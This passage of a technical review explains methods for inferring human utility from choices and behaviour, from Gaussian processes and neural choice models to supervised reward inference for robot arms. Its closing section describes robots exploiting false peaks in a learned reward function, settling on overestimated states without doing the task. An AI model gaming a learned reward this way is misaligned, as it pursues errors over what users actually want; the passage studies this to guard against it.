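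A flexible function can also fit chance patterns in the data, so researchers hold back some choices and check whether the fitted function predicts them. Han, Zegras and colleagues (2020), in *A Neural-embedded Choice Model*, used a Swiss survey in which about 1,200 travellers each made nine choices between a train, a car and a proposed underground line called Swissmetro. They trained the network on 70% of the choices, picked its settings with another 15% and tested it on the remaining 15%. They divided the choices at random, so nearly everyone in the test had also supplied training choices, which made the test easier than predicting the choices of new people.

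### The link remains an assumption

Instead of Bradley–Terry, many methods use a close relative called the probit model:

P(x over y) = Φ((u(x) − u(y)) / σ)

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below t, and σ sets how often the person errs. Wei Chu and Zoubin Ghahramani brought this formula to preference learning with Gaussian processes in 2005. Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga (2023), in *Learning Choice Functions with Gaussian Processes*, point out that it fits two accounts of why people err. In their example, Alice is choosing a laptop. She may be unable to tell apart laptops that she values almost equally, or her utility for each laptop may shift by a random amount every time she chooses.

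When Alice compares two laptops, both accounts give the same formula, apart from the size of σ. They differ when she picks one laptop out of three. Suppose she values all three equally. If random shifts explain her errors, she has a 1/3 chance of picking each laptop. If poor discrimination explains them, the formula treats her pick as the result of two independent comparisons, one with each rejected laptop. Each comparison has a 1/2 chance of favouring the laptop she picked, so the pick has a probability of 1/4. Fitting her choices with the wrong version can bias the inferred utilities, however flexible u is. Benavoli and colleagues think poor discrimination is the better account for laptops, since Alice can read the specifications exactly. That is a judgement about how she thinks, and it could not be tested using only her choices between pairs.

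### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. Before seeing any choices, the researcher states how closely the utilities of two options should go together, given how similar the options are. In symbols, u ~ GP(0, k), which means that the utilities of any set of options follow a joint bell curve with mean zero and covariance k(x, x′). A common formula for k is

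k(x, x′) = exp(−Σᵢ (xᵢ − xᵢ′)² / 2ℓᵢ²)

where xᵢ is the option's ith feature and ℓᵢ, the length-scale, sets how far apart two options can be on that feature before their utilities become unrelated. With a length-scale of half a kilogram, laptops that differ by 100 grams have a correlation of 0.98, and laptops that differ by a kilogram have a correlation of 0.14. Nothing here requires utility to rise or fall steadily with weight. The main assumption is that similar laptops have similar utilities.

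Each comparison then updates the whole function. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a utility function after the choices is proportional to

p(u) × Π Φ((u(chosen) − u(rejected)) / σ)

where p(u) is the prior and Π multiplies over all the comparisons. Suppose that Alice picks a laptop of 1.2 kg over one of 3.2 kg, that σ is 1 and that weight is the only feature. The table gives the result of that single choice.

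| Weight of laptop | Expected utility before | Expected utility after | Standard deviation before | Standard deviation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 kg (chosen) | 0 | +0.46 | 1 | 0.89 |
| 1.3 kg | 0 | +0.45 | 1 | 0.89 |
| 2.2 kg | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3.2 kg (rejected) | 0 | −0.46 | 1 | 0.89 |

The estimated utility of the 1.3 kg laptop rises almost as much as that of the laptop Alice chose, although nobody asked her about the 1.3 kg one. The 2.2 kg laptop is equally far from both, so its estimate doesn't change. The probability that she values the lighter laptop more is now 80%, since her choice might have been a mistake. A predictor that gave only expected utilities would not show how uncertain its estimates still are after one answer.

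With many choices, the exact result is too complicated to compute directly, so most programs approximate it with a bell curve. They also store and invert a table with one row and one column for every option in the data, which becomes slow for large datasets. In a simulated example, Benavoli and colleagues estimated two hidden utility functions from 50 choices and then from 150. With 150 choices, the estimates were closer to the truth and the 95% intervals were narrower.

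The uncertainty can also guide the next question. Bıyık (2022) notes in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, a thesis on robots that learn what their users want, that a single comparison carries little information. Bıyık therefore has the robot ask for the comparison it expects to learn most from. Asking Alice about the 2.2 kg laptop, whose utility is still as uncertain as before, would probably be more useful than asking her again about the 1.2 kg and 3.2 kg laptops.

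Alice may also choose more than one option. If one laptop is faster and another is lighter, she might keep both on a shortlist and reject only a third that is slower and heavier. Benavoli and colleagues' method, ChoiceGP, fits several utility functions to such shortlists and assumes that she rejects a laptop when another scores higher on every function. It also estimates the number of functions, and it found three on each of five engineering datasets that had three hidden functions.

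Forcing a single winner can damage the data. On a dataset about 3D printing, the researchers flipped a coin to pick the winner whenever neither option beat the other on everything. A Gaussian process with one utility function then predicted 74% of held-out choices, compared with 90% for ChoiceGP on the original shortlists. However, the choosers were simulated and behaved exactly as ChoiceGP assumes. A shortlist also doesn't show how much speed Alice would give up for a lighter laptop, which an assistant would need to know to buy one for her.

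### Neural networks

A neural network computes u by multiplying the features by weights, adding the results, passing the sums through a simple curve and often repeating this in further layers. Training lowers a quantity called the loss, which in Han and colleagues' model is

loss = −Σₙ log P(yₙ) + λ‖w‖²

where yₙ is the nth recorded choice and w is the list of weights. The first part is small when the network gave high probabilities to the choices people made. A choice that the network gave a 73% chance adds 0.31, and one that it gave a 5% chance adds 3. The second part grows with the weights, so the network can't push a rejected option's utility towards minus infinity without paying for it. The researcher sets λ by trying several values and keeping the one that best predicts the choices set aside for this purpose.

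A penalty doesn't guarantee sensible utilities. Han and colleagues cite a study by Wang and Zhao in which networks trained on travel choices sometimes implied that an hour of a traveller's time had a negative or even infinite value. Many networks can fit the same choices about equally well, and only some of them give sensible utilities.

Han and colleagues therefore used a network for only part of their model, TasteNet-MNL. The network takes a traveller's income, age and other characteristics and estimates how much that traveller minds a minute of travel. An ordinary formula then combines time and cost into a utility. The researchers pass the network's output through a function that can never be positive, so the model cannot represent a traveller as enjoying delays. This constraint also holds for travellers outside the training data, which a penalty for breaking it could not ensure. However,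 the researcher has to know beforehand that time and cost matter and that nobody likes delays.

*Fully Data-Driven but Interpretable Human Behavioural Modelling with Differentiable Discrete Choice Model*, by Makinoshima, Mitomi and colleagues (2024), describes Diff-DCM, a network that learns the formula for utility from data. It takes the logarithm of each feature, forms weighted sums and then undoes the logarithm. Because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the original numbers, weights of 2 and 1 produce the term x₁²x₂. The utility is a weighted sum of such terms, which the researcher can read as an equation after training. On the simulated data, the researchers also penalised large weights and rounded the powers to whole numbers to keep the equation short.

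These networks treat each choice as separate. A shop manager who orders no detergent today may run out tomorrow, so the order depends on future stock as well as today's costs. If the manager's errors have the form that Bradley–Terry assumes, the probabilities of two orders a and b satisfy

log(P(a) / P(b)) = u(a) − u(b) + γ(V(a) − V(b))

where V(a) is the average value of the situation that a leads to and γ is the discount factor. V depends on u, so traditional methods solve for V again and again as they adjust the utility function. With a neural network, this can take days.

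Oğuz and Bray (2026) avoid this problem in *Training Neural Networks Embedded in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*. They add up the errors in these equations with random weights, and train the network to bring several such sums close to zero. A weighted sum of future values can be rewritten as a weighted sum of immediate utilities. The new weights depend on how one situation leads to another, which the data show, and not on u, so the computer has to find them only once. In a simulation with 5,400 possible situations, finding them took 872 seconds, and each training run then took 20 seconds. The standard method took an average of five days per run, even with runs stopped at one week.

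### Tests with a known utility

To check whether a method recovers utility, researchers can simulate choosers whose utility they set. The table gives the share of held-out choices that each fitted model predicted correctly. The true model can't reach 100% when the simulated choosers sometimes err.

| Simulated chooser | Fitted model | Accuracy of fitted model | Accuracy of true model |
|---|---|---|---|
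| Utility is a weighted sum of two features | Diff-DCM | 89.0% | 89.2% |
| As above, plus a yes/no feature | Diff-DCM | 96.4% | 96.5% |
| Utility includes squares and products | Diff-DCM | 97.1% | 97.5% |
| Follows fixed rules and has no utility | Diff-DCM | 99.7% | – |
| Value of time varies between travellers | TasteNet-MNL | 78.6% | 78.7% |

Diff-DCM predicted best in a test where the simulated choosers had no utility function. Makinoshima and colleagues programmed them to pick one of four options according to whether each of two features was above or below 5. The network still produced four utility equations, which reproduced the rules almost perfectly. The researchers present this as a strength, because real people may not follow a utility function either. But it also means that high accuracy can't show that the fitted utilities measure how much anyone values anything.

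In the test with squares and products, the fitted equations contain the right terms, and options 1 and 3 tie at almost the same point as in the true equations, where x₁ is about 1.53 times x₂. Away from the tie, the fitted differences in utility are wrong. At x₁ = 10 and x₂ = 5, the true utility of option 1 is 63.5 higher than that of option 3, but the fitted difference is 26.1. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 10, the true difference is −81.5 and the fitted one is −86.3. The fitted difference is about 41% of the true one in the first case and 106% in the second, so a different unit of utility can't by itself explain the errors.

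The simulated choosers almost never err when the difference is 26 or 63.5, so their choices don't reveal its size. In the second situation, option 2 beats the other two by a wide margin, so the difference between those two never affects a choice. A predictor trained this way could choose well for someone among the same three options but make serious mistakes on a gamble.

TasteNet-MNL did better at recovering the utilities themselves. From 10,000 simulated choices, it estimated what an hour was worth to new travellers with an average error of 1.6%. Simpler formulas that left out some of the ways income and working hours combine had errors of 10 to 14%, and predicted about 72% of choices. TasteNet-MNL had two advantages over Diff-DCM. The researchers had given it the correct overall form, and the simulated travellers made enough errors to reveal how large the differences in utility were.

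Training can also fail to find a utility function that the network is able to represent. Benavoli and colleagues compared ChoiceGP with ChoiceNN, an earlier neural network for the same task, on ten standard optimisation problems. ChoiceNN did much worse, often because its utilities contradicted even the choices it was trained on. In a smaller example, they generated 500 choices from a single wavy utility function. ChoiceNN found the function when it was limited to learning one. When it was allowed two, training from two random starting points produced two different answers, both inconsistent with the choices. Changing the size of the network did not help. When ChoiceGP was allowed two functions, both of the functions it learned were correct. ChoiceGP adjusts the utilities of the training options directly, whereas a network can only change them through its weights, so its training is more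 likely to get stuck.

Restarting from many random points reduces this risk. Oğuz and Bray simulated a grocery shop whose storage costs depended irregularly on demand, its stock of the product and its stock of everything else. They generated more than a million orders and trained networks with about 90 parameters to recover the cost function. The best results from their two methods explained about 97% of its variation, but over 80% of runs had errors at least 50% larger than those of the best run of the same kind. They calculated that a researcher needs at least 21 starts to have a 99% chance of at least one adequate result. They picked the best runs by comparing them with the true costs, which nobody could do for a real shop.

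### Real travellers and shop managers

Oğuz and Bray applied their method to real orders for 38 detergents at 67 shops in China. Of 1,000 runs, 383 fitted the data almost equally well, so they reported all 383 cost functions. These varied somewhat but agreed on the main pattern, including that costs did not follow the straight lines or simple curves that most earlier work on inventories had assumed. This agreement is somewhat reassuring, but all the runs used the same behaviour model, so any error in that model would affect them all.

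Han and colleagues fitted three ordinary formulas and TasteNet-MNL to the same choices from the Swissmetro survey. The results show that models with similar accuracy can have quite different utilities.

| How the value of time varies between travellers | Accuracy on held-out choices | Average value of a minute on the train |
|---|---|---|
| Same for everyone | 66.0% | 1.34 francs |
| By age, income and purpose of trip | 67.8% | 1.71 francs |
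| By every recorded characteristic, each with a separate effect | 67.8% | 1.85 francs |
| By every recorded characteristic, in any combination (TasteNet-MNL) | 70.3% | 2.33 francs |

From the first row to the last, accuracy rises by about 4 percentage points and the estimated value of a minute rises by 74%. The two middle formulas predict equally well, but their estimates of the value of a minute differ by 8%. These differences would matter a great deal to a planner deciding whether to build a faster line. Han and colleagues trust the network's estimate because the network predicts best and because TasteNet-MNL recovered the true values in simulation. Their argument is reasonable, but it assumes that real travellers resemble the simulated ones, who followed the model's behaviour assumptions exactly.

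Diff-DCM also beat an expert's formula on this survey, by 67.6% to 64.3%. Makinoshima and colleagues used a smaller selection of the choices and a different formula, so their figures aren't comparable with those in the table. Flexibility clearly improves prediction here by a few percentage points, though much of that gain may come from patterns an expert could add to the formula by hand.

### Formulas and black boxes in risky choice

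Gambles are a good test of what a formula adds, because economists have developed detailed theories of how people value them. Experimenters often ask for a certainty equivalent, which is the sure amount that a person considers as good as the gamble. Under expected utility theory, the certainty equivalent c of a gamble that pays z with probability p and otherwise nothing satisfies

u(c) = p × u(z) + (1 − p) × u(0)

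Prospect theory replaces the probability p with a weight w(p), to allow for people who treat a 10% chance as if it were larger. Suppose someone values a 50% chance of €100 at €42. Expected utility theory fits this with u(z) = z^0.8, so that each extra euro is worth a little less than the last. Prospect theory can fit the same answer with a utility of one per euro and a weight of 0.42 on the 50% chance. A second gamble can distinguish these explanations. For a 10% chance of €100, the first predicts an answer of about €6, while a typical weighting curve with w(0.5) = 0.42 predicts about €19.

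In 2021 Peterson and colleagues argued that large datasets and machine learning could reveal patterns in decisions that would otherwise be hard to find. Risky choice had become a popular area for such work. In *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022) asked whether black-box methods keep their advantage when the setting changes. They compared how well expected utility, prospect theory and two flexible methods, random forests and kernel regression, predicted certainty equivalents. When the training and test data came from the same group of participants, the flexible methods were slightly better for most groups.

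The researchers then trained each method on some groups and tested it on others. They divided each method's error on a new group by the lowest error that any method achieved when fitted directly to that group, so a ratio of 1 is about as good as possible. Prospect theory and the random forest both had a ratio of 1.02 at the 5th percentile, so both could predict a new group very well. But the random forest did much worse in its bad cases, with a ratio of 6.42 at the 95th percentile, compared with 2.62 for prospect theory.

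The flexible methods did worse mainly because the gambles changed, not because the people did. When Andrews and colleagues compared only groups that had seen the same gambles, all the methods transferred about equally well. A random forest predicts by averaging the answers to similar gambles in its training data, so if the highest answer there was €50, it can't predict €200 for a gamble with a much larger prize. A formula with u(z) = z^0.8 can be applied to a prize of any size. This advantage matters for utility prediction because most of the outcomes worth asking about are missing from the recorded choices.

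The result covers only one task, and both black boxes predicted the answer directly from the prizes and probabilities, without a utility function. A neural network that supplies u inside the expected utility equation would keep some of the theory's structure and might transfer better. Prospect theory, in turn, would transfer badly to a setting where its assumptions fail.

Another advantage of formulas is that researchers can reuse their parameters. In *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, Einsiedler (2026) predicted certainty equivalents from an existing experiment using parameters drawn from a distribution based on earlier studies, without fitting anything to the participants. She compared these predictions with those of the same theories after fitting. Without fitting, expected utility kept 85% of its predictive power and prospect theory kept 66%. Disappointment aversion,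 in which people give extra weight to results that fall short of what they expected, kept only 3%.

Einsiedler also found that the formulas themselves rule out little conceivable behaviour. Most of the restriction comes from limiting the parameters to values considered plausible in earlier studies. Part of the case for formulas therefore depends on knowledge gathered from other people, which a flexible model can also acquire if it shares data between people.

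### Choosing a method by the amount of data

With only a few dozen choices from one person, a well-tested formula is usually the best option if one exists, as it does for gambles and travel. Its parameters can start at published values and then be adjusted to fit the person's own choices. No such formula exists for films or a chatbot's answers, so a Gaussian process is more suitable. It can learn from a single comparison, it estimates the uncertainty in its predictions, and it can help to choose the next question. But it assumes that similar options have similar utilities, and this has to hold for the features the researcher picked. If Alice cares about the keyboard and the data only include weight, more questions about weight won't help much.

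Several thousand choices are enough to make hybrid models such as TasteNet-MNL practical. In these models, a neural network learns the part of the utility function whose form is unknown, and a formula specifies the rest. Large general-purpose networks are riskier with this much data. Han and colleagues describe two earlier studies that used deep networks to predict choices. One network did no better than standard choice models, and the other did worse despite an extensive search for good settings.

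Hundreds of thousands of choices are enough to train a network with few restrictions from many starting points, but one person will rarely supply that many. Even the 10,000 choices in the Diff-DCM and TasteNet-MNL simulations would take one person about 28 hours at ten seconds each. Large datasets therefore almost always combine many people, and a network trained on them can describe an individual only to the extent that its inputs distinguish that person from the others. Even with this much data, a formula can still be useful for estimating the utility of outcomes unlike those in the data, such as much larger prizes.

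## Training on simulated users whose utility is known

A simulated user can supply any number of choices, and the experimenter knows its utility in advance. A network can therefore learn to predict utility from behaviour by ordinary supervised learning, using examples of behaviour labelled with the utility of the user that produced them.

Suppose each simulated user is a robot arm whose reward function favours one of the objects on a table. One training example might pair a recording of an arm reaching left with that arm's rewards, 1 for the red cup and 0 for the blue one. After training on thousands of such examples, a network can predict a new arm's rewards from its movements. The designers don't have to specify that arms reach towards the object they are rewarded for. If the arms in training always reached away from it, the network would learn that instead.

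*Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (Ho and Griffiths, 2021) distinguishes forward models, which predict behaviour from a person's goals and beliefs, from inverse models, which infer the goals and beliefs from the behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from a forward model, such as Boltzmann rationality, whereas supervised training can learn the inverse model directly from labelled behaviour. The labels show which actions were mistakes, which can't be determined from behaviour alone.

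### ToMnet

An early related approach predicted behaviour instead of utility. Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, trained a network called ToMnet to predict what simulated agents in gridworlds would do next from their earlier behaviour. The name comes from "theory of mind", psychologists' term for the ability to attribute beliefs and desires to others.

ToMnet has three parts. A character net converts records of an agent's past episodes into a short list of numbers that describes the agent. A mental state net does the same for the current episode so far. A prediction net combines both lists with the current state of the gridworld and outputs the agent's next move, the object it will end up taking and the squares it will probably visit.

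In one experiment, the agents planned perfectly but differed in how much they valued four objects. ToMnet never received the agents' rewards and didn't have to infer them. When the researchers limited the character description to two numbers, agents with the same favourite object had similar descriptions, so preferences were easy to identify from the descriptions in this simple case. A researcher would still need labels to convert the descriptions into utilities.

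The researchers then gave a fifth of the agents a large penalty for every move, so these agents usually took the closest object. If an agent had walked a long way to an orange object, ToMnet predicted that it would do so again from any starting point. If the agent had taken the nearest object, the prediction was less certain, since the agent might have liked that object or might just have avoided walking. ToMnet learned this distinction from examples, without a formula for how agents weigh penalties against rewards.

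Rabinowitz and colleagues also used labels for agents' hidden beliefs. They trained agents to report where they thought each object was, and trained ToMnet to predict those reports from the agents' movements. It learned, for example, that agents with a narrow field of view more often hold false beliefs about objects that have moved. But the researchers expected the method not to scale in that form, for two reasons that also apply to utilities: other people's beliefs are rarely available as labels, and nobody could label a belief about every aspect of the world.

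### Learning how a user plans

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) used known rewards to learn a forward model in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. They wanted to learn people's biases from data. In their example, a graduate student starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. An observer who assumes that people only make random errors can't tell whether the student underestimated the work, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later.

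They first train a network to plan as the demonstrator does, using the demonstrator's behaviour in 7,000 gridworlds with known rewards. The network takes a map and a reward function and outputs the probability of each move. For 1,000 new gridworlds with unknown rewards, they then keep the network fixed and gradually adjust the rewards until its output matches what the demonstrator did.

The researchers tested this on 12 kinds of simulated demonstrator. One always acted optimally, two discounted the future inconsistently, one was short-sighted, one was overconfident about where its moves would lead, and one was underconfident. The other six were the same demonstrators with Boltzmann errors added. The table shows the reward a robot collected by planning with the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the maximum.

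| How the observer models the demonstrator | Six demonstrators without random errors | Six demonstrators with random errors | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact planner, assumes optimal behaviour | 95.8% | 48.1% | 71.9% |
| Network trained on optimal behaviour | 86.6% | 47.4% | 67.0% |
| Network trained on Boltzmann-rational behaviour | 74.6% | 84.8% | 79.7% |
| Network trained on this demonstrator's behaviour with known rewards | 86.6% | 92.5% | 89.5% |

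Learning from the demonstrator gave the best average score. However, a network only approximates planning, which lowers its score. When the demonstrator was optimal, the exact planner scored 98.1% and the network trained on the demonstrator's behaviour scored 86.9%. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning the biases. Their results for demonstrators without random errors support that conclusion, since an exact planner with the wrong assumption still beat the learned planner. Their results for demonstrators with random errors count against it, because the exact planner's score fell by half.

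They also tried to learn the planner and the rewards together, without any known rewards. This worked fairly well if they first trained the planner to act optimally, with an average of 86.4%. Without that starting point, the average was only 2.6%, yet this version was the best at predicting behaviour. For the optimal demonstrator, it predicted 72.4% of moves after the researchers rearranged the walls, compared with 62.0% for the network trained on known rewards. As Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem allows, its planner and reward function reproduced the behaviour as a pair, even though the reward function was nearly useless for deciding what to do.

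The exact planner, by contrast, recovered the rewards best but predicted only 25.7% of moves. Several moves are often equally good in these gridworlds, which makes high accuracy difficult for any method, but that doesn't explain why the exact planner predicted so much worse than the others. In this experiment, at least, accuracy in predicting moves would have been a bad way to choose between methods for inferring utility.

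### Supervised Reward Inference

Schwarzer and colleagues leave out the planner and learn the inverse model in one step. Their network has two main parts, an encoder h and a reward head g, so the predictor f(b, s), where s is a state, has the form

f(b, s) = g(s, h(b))

The encoder reads the behaviour b, which consists of one or more recordings. Each recording is a sequence of observations of the scene and doesn't need to include the user's actions. A transformer, the type of network used in language models, converts each recording into 100 numbers. A second network combines these into one list of 256 numbers, which describes what the user wants. The reward head takes this list and a description of the state s and outputs a single number, the reward. The encoder has to process the behaviour only once, after which a robot can calculate the reward of each new state with little computation.

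Training repeats the following steps:

1. Choose 16 training tasks at random. A task consists of one reward function, recordings of a user with that reward function, and a set of states labelled with their rewards.
2. Pick some of the recordings from each task and run them through the encoder.
3. Predict the reward of each labelled state.
4. Average the squared differences between the predicted and true rewards.
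5. Change the weights of both parts slightly to reduce this average.

With K tasks and M labelled states in each, the quantity to minimise over the whole dataset is

loss = (1/KM) Σₖ Σₘ (g(sₖₘ, h(bₖ)) − rₖ(sₖₘ))²

If holding the red cup has a reward of 1 and the network predicts 0.4, that state contributes 0.36 to the sum.

The labelled states don't have to appear in the recordings. A user might only point at a cup, while the labels cover states in which a robot grips the cup, drops it or puts it in the wrong place. The network only has to predict the rewards of individual states, so the reward function can take almost any form. The experimenter doesn't need to write it as a formula with a few unknown numbers, such as the position of a goal.

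### What the predictor converges to

Different users can behave in the same way, so the network needs some way to choose between their utilities. Minimising squared error makes it choose the average. Suppose that 70% of the simulated smokers in the training data enjoy smoking, with a utility of 2.2, and 30% wish they could stop, with a utility of −2.2. If their recorded behaviour is identical, the prediction with the lowest average squared error is

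0.7 × 2.2 + 0.3 × (−2.2) = 0.88

The prediction of 0.88 is the posterior mean, the expected utility given the behaviour. No smoker in the training data has that utility, and the prediction has the wrong sign for 30% of them. If the experimenter had made most of the smokers reluctant, the model would have predicted a negative utility from the same behaviour.

Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the predictions converge to the posterior mean in every state as the number of training tasks grows. They also prove that a robot acting optimally on the predictions will then collect as much true reward, on average, as any robot could after seeing the same behaviour.

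The second result holds because a plan's total reward is a sum, and the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. Suppose a user who makes a certain gesture wants tea with probability 0.6 and coffee with probability 0.4. The drink they want is worth 1, the other is worth 0, and water is worth 0.7 either way. The posterior means are 0.6 for tea, 0.4 for coffee and 0.7 for water, so the robot should bring water. A robot that acted on the user's most probable goal would bring tea, which is worth 0.6 on average.

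The robot in this example can't ask which drink the user meant. If it could, it would need to know that the 0.6 for tea is the average of a utility that is either 1 or 0, and not a utility of 0.6 for every user. The network outputs 0.6 in both cases, whereas a Gaussian process also estimates how uncertain each utility is.

In plain words, the conditions of the theorem are:

- The possible states, observations and actions lie within fixed limits, and so does the total reward, because later rewards count for less or the task ends.
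- The posterior mean changes continuously with the state and the behaviour, without sudden jumps.
- The network's weights lie within fixed limits, and there is a common limit on how sharply its predictions can change between similar inputs.
- Some setting of the weights produces the posterior mean exactly.
- Training finds the setting with the lowest squared error on the training data.
- The training users, with their rewards and behaviour, come from the same distribution as the users whose rewards the network will later predict.
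- The labelled states cover every part of the state space that a robot could reach.

Practical training doesn't meet all of these conditions. It usually finds good weights, but it isn't guaranteed to find the best ones. In the researchers' experiments, the reward jumps by 5 when the robot succeeds, which conflicts with the continuity condition whenever the behaviour reveals the goal exactly. The theorem also doesn't establish how many tasks would be enough.

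The proof does show how errors in the predicted reward affect a robot's performance. If every prediction is within δ of the posterior mean, the robot loses at most

2δ / (1 − γ)

The predicted total for any plan can be off by up to δ/(1 − γ). At worst, the prediction is too high by that amount for the robot's chosen plan and too low by the same amount for the best plan, so the loss is at most 2δ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.01, that is 0.2. This bound holds only if the error is at most δ in every state. A small average error isn't enough, because a robot can seek out the states where the error is large.

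### Tests with flawed demonstrations

Schwarzer and colleagues tested the method in Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. In the reach task, the arm must move its hand to a goal. In the pick-place task, it must grasp an object and carry it to the goal. The goal's position varied at random, and only the simulated user's behaviour revealed it. The users were scripted arms that showed the goal in five ways, all flawed.

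| Kind of demonstration | What the simulated user does | Recordings per task |
|---|---|---|
| Gesture | Starts at a random point and reaches towards the goal for 50 steps | 100 |
| Noisy | Starts at a fixed point and reaches for 150 steps, sometimes heading for a random location | 100 |
| Noisy gesture | Makes the same errors, but starts at a random point and reaches for 50 steps | 100 |
| Displaced | Reaches accurately for a point shifted away from the goal | 1 |
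| Mirrored and circled | Draws a circle around the goal's mirror image | 10 |

The main experiments used 12.8 million labelled states, 10,000 for each of 1,280 training tasks. After training, the predictor received demonstrations of new goals. The researchers used its predicted rewards to train a robot by reinforcement learning, then scored the robot by how close it brought its hand or the object to the real goal. A score of 0 means the average distance was the same as at the start, and 1 means it was zero. Even a perfect robot scores below 1 because it needs time to reach the goal.

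The robot scored 0.822 on pick-place with gestures alone, compared with 0.903 for a robot trained on the true reward. The gestures only showed where the object should go, so the rewards for grasping and lifting it had to come from what the network had learned in other tasks. Three methods that assume near-optimal demonstrations, including direct imitation, all scored about zero. The true-reward score is a better reference than these scores, which aren't very informative because an arm that copies a gesture will never pick anything up and those methods had no labelled tasks to learn from.

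Displaced demonstrations caused almost no trouble. If a goal is 20 centimetres to the right of the centre, a fully mirrored user reaches 20 centimetres to the left, and a method that assumes competence will also go left. The trained predictor had seen enough labelled examples to reverse the error, and its robots performed almost optimally whatever the displacement. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, this user resembles the smoker who usually does what they value less, and the labels determine the sign. But if the displacement moved every target to the centre, all users would make the same horizontal movement, and the predictor could not tell their goals apart however much it was trained.

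Random errors were harder to correct. The robot's score fell as the errors became more frequent, although by less than with the other methods. In one test, the user headed for a random location on 87% of steps, and the predictor could still infer something useful from a single recording and did better with more. How much a user's behaviour depends on what they want therefore matters more than how well they behave, so a user who is always wrong in the same way reveals more about what they want than one who is right some of the time and acts at random otherwise.

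### How much labelled data it needed

The researchers varied the amount of training data using the mirrored and circled demonstrations. Robots trained on the true rewards scored 0.957 on reach and 0.903 on pick-place.

| Task | Number of training tasks | 100 labels per task | 1,000 labels per task | 10,000 labels per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 80 | 0.495 | 0.792 | 0.812 |
| Reach | 320 | 0.780 | 0.866 | 0.893 |
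| Reach | 1,280 | 0.860 | 0.916 | 0.930 |
| Pick-place | 80 | 0.018 | 0.269 | 0.502 |
| Pick-place | 320 | 0.221 | 0.768 | 0.708 |
| Pick-place | 1,280 | 0.614 | 0.715 | 0.784 |

Adding tasks helped more than adding labels to existing tasks. On reach, 128,000 labels across 1,280 tasks gave a score of 0.860, while 800,000 labels across 80 tasks gave 0.812. This fits the theorem, which requires the number of tasks to grow but not the number of labels per task. Extra labels on an existing task only add detail about a user already in the training data, without giving the network another example of how behaviour relates to reward.

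On pick-place with 320 tasks, training with 10,000 labels per task gave a lower score than training with 1,000, but the difference is about the size of the statistical error in each score. The researchers attributed the drop to a network that was too small, and found that larger networks improved steadily with more data.

Schwarzer and colleagues also trained one version that predicts the position of the goal and another that predicts the action the robot should take. Both needed much less data than the version that predicts rewards. On pick-place, with 80 training tasks and 100 labels for each, the reward version scored 0.018 and the action version scored 0.702. The goal version scored 0.764 with 80 tasks and only one label per task, the goal itself. With 1,280 tasks and 10,000 labels, all three scored between 0.76 and 0.80.

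Part of the difference may come from how the robot acted on the predictions. The version that predicted goals used a scripted controller that could already pick up objects, while the version that predicted rewards had to learn this by trial and error. The paper also points out that a small error in the reward function can make an entirely different plan look best, whereas a small error in the goal makes the robot miss slightly.

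Predicting a goal requires knowing in advance that the user's utility depends on the distance to one point, and nobody knows an equivalent fact for most of what people want. Predicting actions avoids this, but somebody has to know the right action in every labelled state, and the predictions become wrong if the environment changes, whereas a reward function can still be used to train a new plan. Learning a reward function needs the extra data partly because it does not assume the form of the utility.

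### A comparison on the earlier gridworlds

A revised version of the paper, for the August 2026 Reinforcement Learning Conference in Montréal, includes a test on the gridworlds of Shah and colleagues. The predictor received the demonstrator's probability of making each move in every square, and used a network designed for images to output a reward for every square at once. As in the original experiment, 7,000 gridworlds had known rewards. Schwarzer and colleagues used 5,000 of these for training and 2,000 to choose the best version of the network. Another 1,000 gridworlds had unknown rewards.

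Schwarzer and colleagues report near-ceiling performance on this benchmark. The direct method learned from no more known rewards than the method with a learned planner did. So the disappointing 2019 results probably came from the difficulty of building a planner out of a neural network and running it backwards, rather than from too little information in the labelled examples.

The direct method is also practical in more settings. The learned planner requires as input what the demonstrator would do in every square, which is possible only in a small gridworld. The standard version of the direct method can work from a few recordings in environments with continuous movement.

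### Rewards that a robot can exploit

The main failure in the Meta-World experiments came from states that the labels didn't cover. Nothing in training corrects the network's predictions for such states, so some predictions will be far too high, and a robot that maximises predicted reward will tend to find those states. Suppose the errors in 1,000 unlabelled states averaged zero and followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5. The largest overestimate would typically be about 1.6, and a robot that could reach any of the states would tend to choose the one with that error.

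Schwarzer and colleagues found that they had to sample states from every region the robot might explore. Otherwise the predicted reward could have false peaks, and the robot would settle on one instead of doing the task. They generated labelled states by moving the hand to random places while opening and closing its gripper. For pick-place, they added states from an expert arm carrying the object to random positions, since random movement would rarely produce such states.

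The labels also had to cover the right states in the right proportions. Suppose that 1% of the labelled states are successes with a bonus of 5, and 10% are states in which the hand is about to grasp the object, with a bonus of 0.3. Ignoring the bonus for success adds 0.25 to the average squared error, while ignoring the one for grasping adds only 0.009. A network too small to learn both will learn the bonus for success. But a robot that gets no reward for approaching the object may never pick it up, and so never reach the bonus for success. This happened often in the pick-place experiments. To reduce the problem, the researchers gradually raised the share of pick-place states during training from 5% to 20%.

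The description of each state must also include everything the reward depends on. Meta-World's rewards depend partly on where the hand and the object started, which its standard state description leaves out, so the researchers added this information for the predictor. They could look up what was missing in the simulator, but nobody has a complete list of what a person's utility depends on.

Methods that assume the user is competent can get some protection against false peaks by keeping the robot close to what the user did. This doesn't help when the user only made a gesture. The researchers suggest, but did not test, keeping the robot close to the labelled states or labelling in rounds, where the experimenter would let the robot explore, label the states it visits and train again. Both would make exploitation less likely, but neither would make the predicted reward safe to maximise as far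 as possible, as ambitious value learning requires.

### The behaviour model in the training data

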